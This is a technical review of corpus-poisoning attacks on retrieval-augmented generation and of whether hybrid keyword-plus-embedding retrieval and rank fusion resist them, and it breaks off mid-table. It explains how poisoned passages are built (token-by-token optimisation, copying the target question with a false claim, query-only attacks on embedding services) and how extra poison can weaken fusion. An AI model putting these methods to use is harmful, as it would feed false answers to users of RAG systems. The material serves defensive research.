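# Hybrid and Ensemble Retrieval as a Defence Against Poisoned Passages

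## How do keyword search and embedding search rank passages, and how are they poisoned?

Hybrid retrieval searches a collection of texts by merging two rankings, one from a keyword formula and one from a neural network that compares meanings. An embedding ensemble merges the rankings of several such networks. Search engineers combine rankings mostly to get better results, since keyword matching and neural matching fail on different queries. Anyone who can add text to a collection can also try to write a passage that ranks highly. Security researchers study combined rankings because a passage tuned to one ranking method may do badly under another.

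The concern is most pressing in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using passages from a document collection. A search component, the retriever, scores the passages against the user's question and adds the best few to the model's input. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the purpose as grounding the model's output in outside documents so that it makes fewer factual errors. Because an operator can update what the system knows by changing the collection, without retraining the model, an outsider who can write to the collection can also change the answers.

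### Dense retrieval

Dense retrieval depends on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training moves a question and the passages that answer it towards nearby vectors. Many systems have two encoders, one for questions (E₁) and one for passages (E₂), though a single network can do both jobs. The score of a passage p for a question q is usually the dot product of their vectors:

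score(q, p) = E₁(q) · E₂(p) = |E₁(q)| × |E₂(p)| × cos θ

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Some systems use only the cosine, so length does not affect the score. The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the top k, where k is often 5, 10 or 20. Passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the operator can compute them once and store them.

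Embedding search can rank a passage first even if it shares no words with the question, which is the method's main attraction. However, nobody can tell from the text why a passage got its score. Another weakness of the dot product is that a passage with an unusually long vector scores higher on every question it is even loosely related to.

### BM25

BM25 is the standard keyword-ranking formula. It dates from the early 1990s, needs no training, and remains a strong baseline. In the textbook form, which Stanford NLP Group's *Okapi BM25* sets out, the score of a passage is a sum over the words of the query, and each word contributes:

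log(N / n) × (k₁ + 1) × f / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A) + f)

N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage being scored, L is the length of that passage, and A is the average passage length. The constants k₁ and b are adjustable, with k₁ commonly set between 1.2 and 2 and b to 0.75.

The logarithm measures rarity. Many of the experiments below use a collection of 2.68 million passages. In a collection of that size, a word that appears in half the passages has a weight of about 0.7 (in natural logarithms), and one that appears in only a hundred has a weight of about 10.2. A name or a technical term therefore counts for far more than "what" or "the".

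The rest of the formula depends on how often the word occurs, and it levels off quickly. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.38, five by 1.77 and fifty by 2.15. The ceiling is 2.2. This flattening, called saturation, makes crude repetition a poor strategy.

The parameter b controls how much a passage's length affects its score. A single occurrence of a term gets a multiplier of 0.71 in a passage twice the average length and 1.26 in a passage half the average length. The reasoning is that long texts contain more words of every kind.

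BM25 gives a passage with none of the query's words a score of zero, however relevant the passage is. This known weakness is why dense retrieval took over much of the field. However, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) notes that early dense retrievers often did worse than BM25 on subject matter outside their training data. To rank highly under BM25, a poisoned passage must include the query's words, especially the rare ones.

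### Two conditions for a successful poisoning

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds text to the collection without changing the models. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) write in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker could make malicious edits to Wikipedia, publish fake news pages for a crawler to collect, or use insider access to a company's files. The attacker in their study chooses a question and the false answer they want the system to give.

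They derive two conditions for this. The retriever must return the poisoned passage among its top k, and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its input. Their comparison of attacks on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, shows that an attack can meet the first condition and still fail the second. They added five poisoned passages per question to a system that retrieved five. When each passage was only the question, the poison filled all five places, but the language model gave the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions because the passages contained nothing to mislead it. When each passage was a false but relevant text without the question, the poison filled about half of the places and the model gave the attacker's answer for 69% of questions. When each passage combined the question with the false text, the poison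 filled 96% of the places and the model gave the attacker's answer for 97% of questions.

The split is less clear on another dataset, HotpotQA, where the false text alone took 99% of the places and produced the attacker's answer every time. A false text about the right subject already resembles the question, and in some collections that resemblance is enough to get it retrieved.

Because of the two conditions, experiments need two measures. The retrieval success rate is the share of target questions for which at least one poisoned passage appears in the top k. The answer success rate is the share for which the language model gives the attacker's answer. Papers name these measures differently. Li and colleagues use ASR@20, for "attack success rate", to mean retrieval into the top 20, while Zou and colleagues use ASR for the share of wrong answers. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports retrieval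 into the top ten as HR@10, and *MIRAGE* (2025) defines retrieval and generation success separately. Retrieval success also depends on k. A poisoned passage in fifteenth place counts as a success at k = 20 but has no effect on a system that passes only the top five passages to its language model.

### Optimising a passage token by token

The best-known attack on dense retrieval addresses only the first condition. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to get a handful of passages in a collection of millions retrieved for a large share of all questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They assumed the attacker had full access to the embedding model and a sample of typical questions.

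They began by clustering the sample, so that questions with nearby vectors fell into the same group, and they assigned one passage to each group. No single vector lies close to questions about basketball and about plant cells at the same time, so several passages cover more ground than one. Each passage started as an ordinary text drawn at random from the collection. A program then changed it one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of a word), looking for changes that raised the passage's average similarity to the questions in its group:

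average over the group's questions q of E₁(q) · E₂(passage)

Testing every token in the vocabulary at every step would take too long, so Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a 2018 technique for misleading text classifiers. Their version uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the token's internal vector would raise the similarity fastest, to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. The program then computes the true similarity for only the most promising candidates and picks the best. The main experiments ran this process for 5,000 steps on passages of 50 tokens.

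The average of a passage's dot products with a cluster of questions equals its dot product with the cluster's average vector, so the attack amounts to finding a text whose vector points towards the middle of the cluster. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used this shortcut to cut the computing time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, also aimed at the average vector but used a more effective search.

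The output is usually gibberish because the objective measures only similarity and has no term for grammar or sense. The attack keeps any replacement that raises similarity, whatever it does to the surrounding sentence. One passage that Zhong and colleagues optimised for a group of basketball questions includes the run "bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". A few of the words are topical (Bill Russell was a basketball player, and the Bulls are a team), but they sit among tokens that no reader would connect with the sport. Newer embedding models with multilingual vocabularies give stranger results. Li and colleagues show passages from their 2026 tests that switch between scripts and languages within a line.

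Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their gibberish passages from real Wikipedia text almost perfectly by how improbable the wording was. A filter for nonsense cannot be the whole defence, though, because later work has added fluency to the attack's objective, as they expected.

The passages also had abnormally long vectors. A text's vector cannot point exactly at many different questions, so the search raised the dot product by making the vectors longer. Much of the attack's success against Contriever, an embedding model from 2022, depended on this length. When Zhong and colleagues capped it, the attack's retrieval success fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%.

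They tried the same idea on BM25, searching for the passage with the highest BM25 score for a group of questions. The search produced a single word repeated many times, such as fifty copies of "what". Adding fifty such passages to the collection had no effect on the results. Because of saturation and the low weight of common words, a genuine passage with one rare word from the question easily outscores a passage that only repeats "what".

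The best-known results, from 2023, are still widely cited but are now mainly of historical interest. With Contriever, a single poisoned passage reached the top 20 for 84% of the Natural Questions test queries. Other models of the period resisted better, but with 500 poisoned passages, all the main models tested returned a poisoned passage for at least half of the queries. The table gives the percentage of queries with a poisoned passage in the top 20 after an attacker with full access adds 50 passages to the Natural Questions collection.

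| Embedding model | Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Rerun by Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web search data | 80.9 | 96.0 | – |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | – |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | – |
| BGE-M3 | – | – | 21.2 |
| Linq | – | – | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 | – | – | 5.2 |
| GTE | – | – | 0.0 |

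The researchers who reran the attack broadly confirmed the original results, but they found one large discrepancy for the fine-tuned Contriever, which they could not explain and suspected was a typing error. The 2026 column is more relevant to anyone building a system today. Linq, Qwen3 and GTE are built on large language models, and the old attack is much less effective against them. GTE returned no poisoned passages on any of the three datasets tested, but Linq's figure on HotpotQA was 43.8%.

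The low figures in the table come from an attack that targeted all questions at once, which is the hardest target, and used a fairly weak method of searching for tokens, so they don't show that the models are safe. Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted questions about one subject, such as Harry Potter, and appended optimised tokens to a message of the attacker's choosing. Across nine embedding models, they found that poison amounting to 0.0001% of the collection or less could reach the top results for most questions on a subject, although results varied greatly between models. When the attack targeted a single known question, the poisoned passage consistently ranked first. They also found that Contriever was abnormally easy to attack and that models using the dot product were more vulnerable than those using the cosine. The early literature relied heavily on Contriever, so it probably overstated the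 danger of the basic attack to other models.

### Copying the question

Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need these techniques. Their simplest attack, which requires no access to the retriever, puts the target question at the front of the passage and a short false text after it. They reasoned that no text resembles a question more than the question itself. An ordinary language model writes the false text, which reads like an encyclopaedia entry or a news item.

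With five such passages per question, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and with Google's PaLM 2 language model writing the answers, the answer success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. Zou and colleagues also tested a version with full access to the retriever, which replaced the copied question with optimised text. More of its passages were retrieved on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but the answer success rates were no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%. Copying had left little room for improvement, and optimisation sometimes damaged the wording. Optimisation also took about 26 seconds of computing per passage, while copying took almost none.

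These results come from 100 questions per dataset and three dense retrievers that are now old. The larger limitation is that the attacker must know roughly what users will ask. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) keeps the question in the passage and adds a claim that the correct answer is out of date. The paper reports that the simple form of this attack fails when a user asks a different question that draws on the same fact, and it uses a language model to write a more general version. The basic method is still a standard test. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which evaluates a layered defence, uses a passage that repeats the question word for word and then asserts the false answer in an authoritative tone.

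### What the attacker knows

Full access means that the attacker has the embedding model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Attackers can plausibly get this access. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time of their study were open, and Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an Nvidia product whose default embedding model anyone can download. Some attacks assume access to more than the retriever. *Joint-GCG* (2025) optimises a passage against the retriever and the answering language model together, with full access to both.

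An attacker without access to the real model can optimise a passage against a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one. Success depends heavily on the quality of the substitute. Using another public model is easy. Training a copy to imitate the target's behaviour takes more work, but Li and colleagues caution in their 2026 study that it could bring the attacker much closer to the results of full access.

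An attacker with only query access cannot see inside the model but can send it text and see either a ranked list of results or the vectors themselves, which commercial embedding services return to paying users. This can be enough to poison a collection. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for searching over text, includes an attack that needs only such a service. Ten passages inserted into a collection of eight million reached the top results for most of the paper's Harry Potter queries. *TROPT* describes the service-only version as the strongest attack tested so far on proprietary embedding models.

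The attacker with the least access can only add text and cannot see any part of the retriever. Query-copying passages need only this access, as does the attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026), which adds one document per question without knowing which embedding model the system uses. *ToxicRAG* calls this setting "not knowledge-free" because the attacker still knows the target questions and has their own language model to write and check the text.

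The usual labels do not clearly distinguish these levels of access. "White-box" reliably means full access, but "black-box" has no fixed meaning. Tran and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the retriever and see its results, while Zou and colleagues use it for one who cannot query the retriever at all.

How much an attacker knows about users' questions is separate from how much they know about the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish an attacker who knows the exact questions, one who knows only their subject, and one who has a general sample of what people ask. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a growing group of attacks that do not require the attacker to know the exact question. *MIRAGE* assumes the least knowledge, with an attacker who knows neither the questions nor their topics and has to guess them by simulating users. An attacker with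 full access to the model but no idea what users will ask may be worse placed than one who knows only the question.

The hypothesis behind combined retrieval is that a passage optimised against one retriever should score poorly with another. A token-replacement passage ranks highly because of peculiarities in one embedding model, such as the way it maps odd strings of tokens to vectors or, in Contriever's case, its tolerance of very long vectors. BM25 computes no vectors, and a second embedding model with different training should have different peculiarities. Zhong and colleagues found that their optimised passages almost never carried over to another retriever. A copied question doesn't depend on these peculiarities, because it contains every word that BM25 counts and any competent embedding model should place it close to the query.

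## Does a passage optimised for one embedding model work on another?

In the simplest test, direct transfer, researchers optimise passages against one embedding model (the source), add them unchanged to a collection that a different model (the target) searches, and count how often the target returns them. The target almost never returns gibberish made by token replacement. It more often returns passages that keep words from the question or from a genuine document on the same subject, but many of those retrievals would have happened without any optimisation.

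### Token-replacement passages

In 2025, Li and colleagues reran the token-replacement attack and tested whether it transferred between seven dense retrievers: Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, two versions of DPR (one trained on Natural Questions alone and one on several datasets), ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+. They made sets of 10 and 50 passages against each model, added them to the Natural Questions collection, and searched it with the other six models. An attack counted as a success if a poisoned passage reached the top 20. The success rate was 0.0% for most of the 42 source-target pairs and low for the few others. They found the same on MS MARCO.

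The seven models included closely related ones, such as Contriever and a version of it fine-tuned on web search data. An attacker with full access to either of these two succeeds on more than 95% of Natural Questions queries with 50 passages. Passages optimised for one transferred only slightly, if at all, to the other, even though one would expect these two models to be the most likely to share a weakness.

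In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They kept Contriever and added BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, and six retrievers built on large language models. Three of the six (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) are general-purpose, and three (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) are further trained for questions that require reasoning. They made 50 passages against each model for each of three datasets and tried them on every other model, with five random seeds. Every cross-model success rate was below 1%, even against Contriever, where the same method with full access succeeds on 89% to 99% of questions.

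Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer, because the passages rarely or never worked on the models they were made for. Passages made against GTE never reached GTE's own top 20. On MS MARCO, passages made against Qwen3, Linq and ReasonIR each succeeded on fewer than 1% of questions on their own models, and so did ReasonIR's on HotpotQA. These cases make up 7 of the 24 combinations of source model and dataset, and 49 of the 168 cross-model results.

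The other 119 results do test whether passages transfer, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The best evidence comes from the passages optimised for Contriever on all three datasets, and from those optimised for BGE-M3 and Linq on HotpotQA, which succeeded on 55% and 44% of questions, respectively, against the model they were made for. Each of these sets succeeded on fewer than 1% of questions against every other model.

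In both studies, the attacker's passages had to work on unseen questions about any subject, in collections of millions of texts. The studies with higher transfer rates mostly tested easier tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Attacks that transfer better

*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits two regularities in embedding models. Shuffling a sentence's words hardly changes its vector, and a few words affect it far more than the rest. In "Which animal is the fastest?", deleting "animal" or "fastest" moves the vector a long way, while deleting "is" or "the" barely moves it.

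The DIGA attack uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a pool of candidate passages, scores each by its similarity to the average vector of a group of questions, and recombines the best ones. It needs the embedding model's vectors but not its gradients. It also uses TF-IDF weighting to favour distinctive words. Like BM25, TF-IDF gives rare words more weight, so from the start DIGA favours the kind of words that raise a passage's score in keyword search.

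Wang and colleagues made 50 passages to target GTR-base, an embedding model from Google, and tested them on ANCE, DPR and BM25. For comparison, they also ran token replacement and Vec2Text, a model trained to turn a vector back into readable text. The table gives the percentage of questions with a poisoned passage in the top 20.

| Attack | GTR-base (source) | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
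| Token replacement | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vec2Text | 38.7 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DIGA | 44.3 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Token replacement was the strongest attack on the source model, GTR-base, and the only one that failed completely on all the other models. The other two attacks kept some of their effect on ANCE and very little on DPR. DPR also resists full-access attacks better than ANCE does, so the difference may be due more to how robust each model is in general than to how similar it is to GTR-base.

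Wang and colleagues call DIGA's transfer to BM25 "excellent" and attribute it to the query words in its passages. The explanation is plausible, but "excellent" overstates the result. DIGA's 2.9% is about nine of the 323 test questions, against about five for Vec2Text. The collection, a set of medical documents called NFCorpus, also had only 3,600 documents, so 50 poisoned passages made up about 1.4% of the total, compared with 0.002% in the Natural Questions experiments. On Natural Questions, DIGA reached the top 20 of its own source model for only 5.2% of questions, so there was little success to transfer to other models.

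Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know the questions. Their attack takes a document that already ranks first for some query and rewrites it so that a reader would find it useless while the model's vector for it hardly moves. One neural network learns to reconstruct a text from the vectors that the embedding model computes for its tokens. A second, smaller network shifts those vectors, and its training minimises

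distance between old and new vectors − min(difference in wording, 5)

A low value requires nearby vectors and different words. The cap of 5 stops the second term from swamping the first.

The documents were optimised against SimLM, an embedding model trained on MS MARCO, using up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. They were then tested on four other rankers, of which only DPR is an embedding model that gives each text a single vector. The others were SimLM's companion re-ranker, which processes the query and document together; ColBERTv2, which compares the two texts token by token; and RankLLaMA, which is built on a large language model. The new attack transferred better than token replacement on most datasets. DPR was almost always harder to attack than the SimLM re-ranker or ColBERTv2.

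Their measure of success is lenient. An attack succeeds if the altered document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant one, and queries in one dataset, TREC DL 19, have 95 relevant documents on average. On that dataset, adding random noise to a document's vectors succeeded by this measure against SimLM itself in 74% of rankings, but the result reached the top ten in only 2%. The measure can show which attack transfers better, but it is a poor guide to how often a user would see the poisoned text.

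The attack that transferred best was a crude baseline that replaced 30% of a document's words with random ones. The researchers discount it because the result still resembles the original, and they wanted text that a reader would find irrelevant. Their own attack beats token replacement, and their measurements point to shared vocabulary as the reason more than to the greater fluency they suggest. The table gives the figures for Natural Questions. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model (lower is more fluent), and BLEU measures overlap with the original document's wording.

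| Attack on SimLM | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of 30% of words | 2,889 | 0.35 |
| The new attack | 231 | 0.10 |
| Token replacement | 8,022 | 0.03 |

The attacks rank in the same order for transfer as they do in the overlap column. Fluency does not seem to be the main cause, since the new attack's text is by far the most fluent but does not transfer best. The overlap figures fall in the same order on five of the six datasets, the exception being Quora, a collection of very short questions. Only three attacks are compared, but the result suggests that the effect of a real document's words carries over between models. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim has no reason to avoid those words.

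*Joint-GCG* reports the highest transfer rates of these studies, but such rates are easy to misread. Its attack optimises a short string of tokens and adds it to a passage that already contains the user's question and a false text. The transfer test used 100 MS MARCO questions with one poisoned passage each, and an attack succeeded if the passage reached the top five. The two retrievers were the fine-tuned Contriever and BGE-base, an English embedding model from the same family as BGE-M3. Passages optimised against BGE reached Contriever's top five for 96% or 100% of questions, depending on which of two language models the attack also targeted. Passages optimised against Contriever reached BGE's top five for 87% and 80% of questions, respectively.

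These numbers are easier to interpret alongside the paper's other results, because on their own they seem to contradict the near-zero rates for token replacement. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the passage reached each retriever's top five.

| How the passage was made | Contriever | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Copied question and false text, no optimisation | 98 | 70 |
| Optimised against the language model only | 96 | 73–74 |
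| Optimised against the other retriever and the language model | 96–100 | 80–87 |
| Optimised against this retriever and the language model | 100 | 99 |

Optimisation could add almost nothing on Contriever, because the copied question alone reached the top five for 98% of questions. The results are more informative on BGE, where tokens optimised against Contriever raised the rate from 70% to between 80% and 87%. Part of that gain might come from having any extra tokens in the passage, so the better baseline is the 73–74% for passages optimised against the language model alone. The remaining gain of 6 to 14 percentage points seems to come from transfer between the retrievers. This estimate is rough, since it rests on 100 questions and one pair of models. It is still the clearest sign in these experiments that optimising against one embedding model can help on another, though the effect is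 much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

*SilentRetrieval* also reports high transfer, 64.7% on average. Such figures need to be compared with results for unoptimised text, which Ben-Tov and Sharif provide for nine embedding models. They took a toxic statement unrelated to the question, filled the space after it with the question's own words, and added the passage to a collection of 8.8 million. The statement alone never reached the top ten. With the question added, it reached the top ten for 31% of questions on ANCE, 33% on MiniLM, 59% on E5, 90% on Arctic and 96% on Contriever. The same text worked to some degree on all nine models without being optimised for any of them.

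### Why gibberish passages fail on other models

The most likely explanation is that training constrains how embedding models score ordinary text, but not most of the text that a token-replacement search can produce. A search run on model A raises the similarity between a passage and a group of questions as model A computes it. Model B computes its own vectors for both. The two models tend to agree on ordinary text because both learned to put questions near passages that answer them. But with the 30,522-token vocabulary of BERT, the language model behind many embedding models, there are about 10²²⁴ possible passages of 50 tokens, and almost none of them are ordinary text. When the search finds an extreme score on model A, there is therefore no reason to expect one from model B. A passage that contains the question's words is closer to the text that both models learned from.

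This account fits the results above, though none of the experiments tested it directly. Li and colleagues speculated more specifically in 2025 that transfer fails because models represent individual tokens differently. The attack does use a model's token vectors to shortlist replacements, but it makes the final choice by true similarity, which depends on the whole model, so differences in token vectors can only be part of the cause. The results for the two Contrievers also count against this explanation, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's token vectors only a little, yet transfer was still slight at best.

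Optimised text that looks like gibberish can contain words relevant to the query. For the question "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the passage that Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised against E5 contains "cassidy", "horse" and "name", along with pieces of "Hopalong". One of their strings for Harry Potter questions reads "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". The search did not require relevant words, but selected them because they raise the similarity score. Other retrievers should match passages like these more easily than older optimised passages. Relevant words may also explain the gain that *Joint-GCG* reported on BGE, though neither study separates their effect from that of the other words.

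Some optimised passages also lose their effect when converted to ordinary text. A token-replacement search works on a list of tokens, but an attacker can only add text to a collection, and the model may split that text into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this weakened the older attack even on the model it was made for. On Contriever, the attack reached the top ten for 49% of known questions, about half the rate for a passage stuffed with the question. A model with a different vocabulary will almost certainly split the text differently. This may have contributed to the failures in the 2026 study, whose models use several vocabularies, but it explains less in the 2025 study, where most of the models share BERT's vocabulary.

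Vector length is a better-documented cause, at least for Contriever. In a separate experiment, where the attacker had no sample of the questions, Li and colleagues found that passages optimised against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, which also uses the dot product, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, an increase of only 8%. How much an attacker can lengthen vectors therefore depends on the model. There is no reason to expect a passage that relies on length to get an unusually long vector from another model, and length has no effect in a model that scores by cosine.

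Vector length may also help explain why passages optimised on other models fail on Contriever, since a search run on another model doesn't select for text to which Contriever gives a long vector. But length can't explain every failure, because the passages for BGE-M3 and Linq that worked on HotpotQA also failed to transfer, and nothing suggests that they depended on long vectors.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that having related base models isn't enough for a passage optimised for one embedding model to work on another. Contriever, DPR and Dragon+ are all based on BERT, and ReasonEmbed in the 2026 study is built on the same family of language models as Qwen3, yet transfer was close to zero in every case. Shared training data doesn't seem to be enough either, since the fine-tuned Contriever, TAS-B and Dragon+ were all trained on MS MARCO. However, none of these studies varied only the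 base model or only the training data, so they don't rule out that similarity in either one sometimes helps.

The shape of a model's vector space might also matter. Some models crowd the vectors of unrelated texts into a narrow part of the space. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such models tended to be easier to attack with full access, perhaps because one passage can then be close to many questions. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on MS MARCO in 2026, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. That is a very small sample, and four of the seven had attack success rates below 1%. Both findings concern direct attacks, and neither study shows that crowding makes a passage optimised for one model more likely to work on another.

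### What direct transfer cannot show

A direct-transfer test uses whatever source model is available. A more determined attacker could train an imitation of the target from its responses to queries, optimise passages against the imitation, and use them on the real system. Much of the earlier research on attacking search systems without full access uses this method. Li and colleagues left it out of their 2026 study because training good imitations of several large retrievers is expensive, and a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is. They list attacks through a faithful imitation as an open threat that could approach the results of full access. Li, Lupart and colleagues also left the method out because of its cost.

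It is unknown how closely the imitation must match the target. Results for the two Contrievers suggest that a shared design and starting point are not enough, and that the copy would have to behave like the target on strange text as well as on ordinary questions. The near-zero transfer rates don't apply to a query-only attacker who skips the imitation and optimises against the target's own responses, as *TROPT* does with commercial embedding services.

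The near-zero rates and the full-access figures also come from the same fairly weak search, which targets all questions at once. In 2026, token replacement succeeded on at most 11% of questions on Qwen3, even with full access. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a smaller version of Qwen3 with their own method, targeting one known question at a time, the passage reached the top ten every time. The token replacement results don't show whether a stronger search would produce passages that transfer better, because it finds more of the relevant words, or worse, because it fits them more closely to the source model.

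Transfer between models is also different from transfer between sets of questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised passages using MS MARCO queries and found that they still worked on questions about finance and science when the embedding model stayed the same. But Wang and colleagues found that DIGA's passages lost at least 90% of their success on another dataset. If passages carry over to new questions, an attacker who knows which model a system uses can prepare them without access to its users or documents.

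That knowledge can be easy to get. OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can search a user's own documents, uses the open model MiniLM by default, which had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI and added ten passages they had already optimised against MiniLM using MS MARCO queries. They asked 20 new questions about Harry Potter. A poisoned passage appeared in the top three results for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% when they added the same negative message without the optimised text. The language model's answer was negative about Harry Potter in 35% of cases. The attack worked even though the application had split up the passages and mixed some of them with text from the books. It didn't need to transfer between models, because the passages were optimised against the same model that OpenWebUI used.

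## How does combining rankings treat a passage that only one retriever favours?

A passage optimised for one embedding model tends to rank high with that model and low, or not at all, with BM25. Its place in a hybrid system's results then depends on the fusion rule, the formula that merges the two lists. One common rule adds ranks, and another adds rescaled scores. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) reviewed the documentation of search products in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain recommend adding ranks or offer no other method, while OpenSearch and Weaviate add rescaled scores by default. Both rules can push the poisoned passage down, but how far depends mostly on how many genuine passages do reasonably well with both retrievers.

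### Adding up ranks

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the retrievers' scores and uses only positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give the formula:

RRF score(p) = sum, over the lists that contain p, of 1 / (60 + rank of p)

First place in a list scores 1/61 (about 0.0164), and hundredth place scores 1/160 (about 0.0063). Search systems normally merge only the top of each list, so many passages have a rank in just one. The system in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which finds the scientific papers behind social media posts, merges two lists of 100. It gives a passage missing from one list an infinite rank there, so the passage scores zero for that list.

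Suppose dense retrieval ranks a poisoned passage first and BM25's list does not include it. The poisoned passage scores 1/61. A genuine passage at rank r in both lists scores 2/(60 + r), so it beats the poisoned passage at any rank down to 61st. With lists of 100, a genuine passage that is last in one list still beats the poisoned passage if it is 38th or better in the other.

These conditions are easy to meet, but only for passages that appear in both lists. A passage that BM25 ranks second and dense retrieval omits scores 1/62 and ranks below the poisoned passage. If only four passages appear in both lists, and all four beat the poisoned passage, it comes fifth. It may come sixth if dense retrieval omits the passage that BM25 ranks first, because the two then have the same score. Chauhan and Agarwal found such ties frequent and broke them by document identifier, which is unrelated to relevance.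 In a system that passes five passages to its language model, the identifiers could therefore determine whether the poisoned passage is included.

Under reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), an attacker gains nothing by raising a passage's similarity once it ranks first in the dense list, because its score stays at 1/61.

The constant k, here 60, sets how strongly RRF favours passages that appear in both lists. A genuine passage with the same rank in both lists must be (k + 1)th or better to beat the poison, so with k = 5 it must be sixth or better. Cormack and colleagues wrote that the constant reduces the effect of high rankings by outlier systems, which is what a defender wants, but they chose 60 because it gave good search results in a pilot. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) found that k = 5 ranked relevant passages higher than k = 60 on eight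 of nine datasets and tied on the ninth. The gains were small, and an operator who tunes k for relevance alone could lose much of the protection without noticing.

Weighting the two lists also changes the threshold. If the dense list carries 70% of the weight, a genuine passage ranked equally in both lists must be 27th or better to beat the poison. If the dense list carries 30%, every passage that appears in both lists of 100 beats the poison, and so do the top 82 passages in the BM25 list, whether or not dense retrieval found them. However, the 30% weighting would help an attacker who targeted BM25 instead.

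### How many passages two lists share

BM25 and dense retrieval can have very little overlap in the passages they return. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, measured this overlap for DPR on five sets of questions about Wikipedia. They divided the number of passages in both lists by the number of distinct passages across the two. For Natural Questions, the overlap was 6.1% for lists of 20 (about two shared passages) and 5.2% for lists of 100 (about ten). For the other four question sets, it was between 4.1% and 9.2% at these lengths.

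With so few shared passages, a poisoned passage that is first in DPR's list and missing from the other would come about third when RRF merges lists of 20. With lists of 100, it would come between seventh and eleventh, since about six of the ten shared passages should be in the top 61 of both lists and so outrank it, and some of the other four would too. Longer lists would therefore keep the poisoned passage out of the top five but not the top 20. These are rough estimates from averages, and results will vary between questions.

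Lengthening the lists further helps less and less. Two lists of 1,000 share about 80 passages in the same data, but a passage ranked 1,000th in one list must rank fourth or higher in the other to outrank the poisoned passage.

The overlap between two retrievers' rankings depends on the pair. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) compares DPR (2020) with a dense model trained to imitate BM25, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. On Natural Questions, DPR's overlap with BM25 was 0.10 and the imitator's was 0.51. Pairing BM25 with the imitator would put many more genuine passages in both lists. But the imitator presumably scores passages on many of the same words as BM25, so a single poisoned passage could more easily rank highly with both. Dissimilar retrievers make it harder for any passage, poisoned or genuine, to appear in both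 lists.

An attacker can also reduce the overlap by adding more passages. If 50 poisoned passages take the top 50 places in the dense list for a question, every genuine passage drops 50 places in that list. A genuine passage that originally had the same rank in both lists now outranks the top poisoned passage in the combined ranking only if that rank was 41st or better, compared with 61st before. If each list holds only 20 passages, 20 poisoned passages would fill the dense list, and no genuine passage could appear in both.

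### More than two lists

The calculation extends to any number of retrievers. With m lists, a poison that is first in j of them and absent from the rest scores j/61, and a genuine passage at rank r in all m lists scores m/(60 + r). The genuine passage wins when

r < 61m/j − 60

The table gives the worst rank at which it still wins.

| Number of lists | Poison first in 1 | Poison first in 2 | Poison first in 3 | Poison first in 4 |
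|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | never | – | – |
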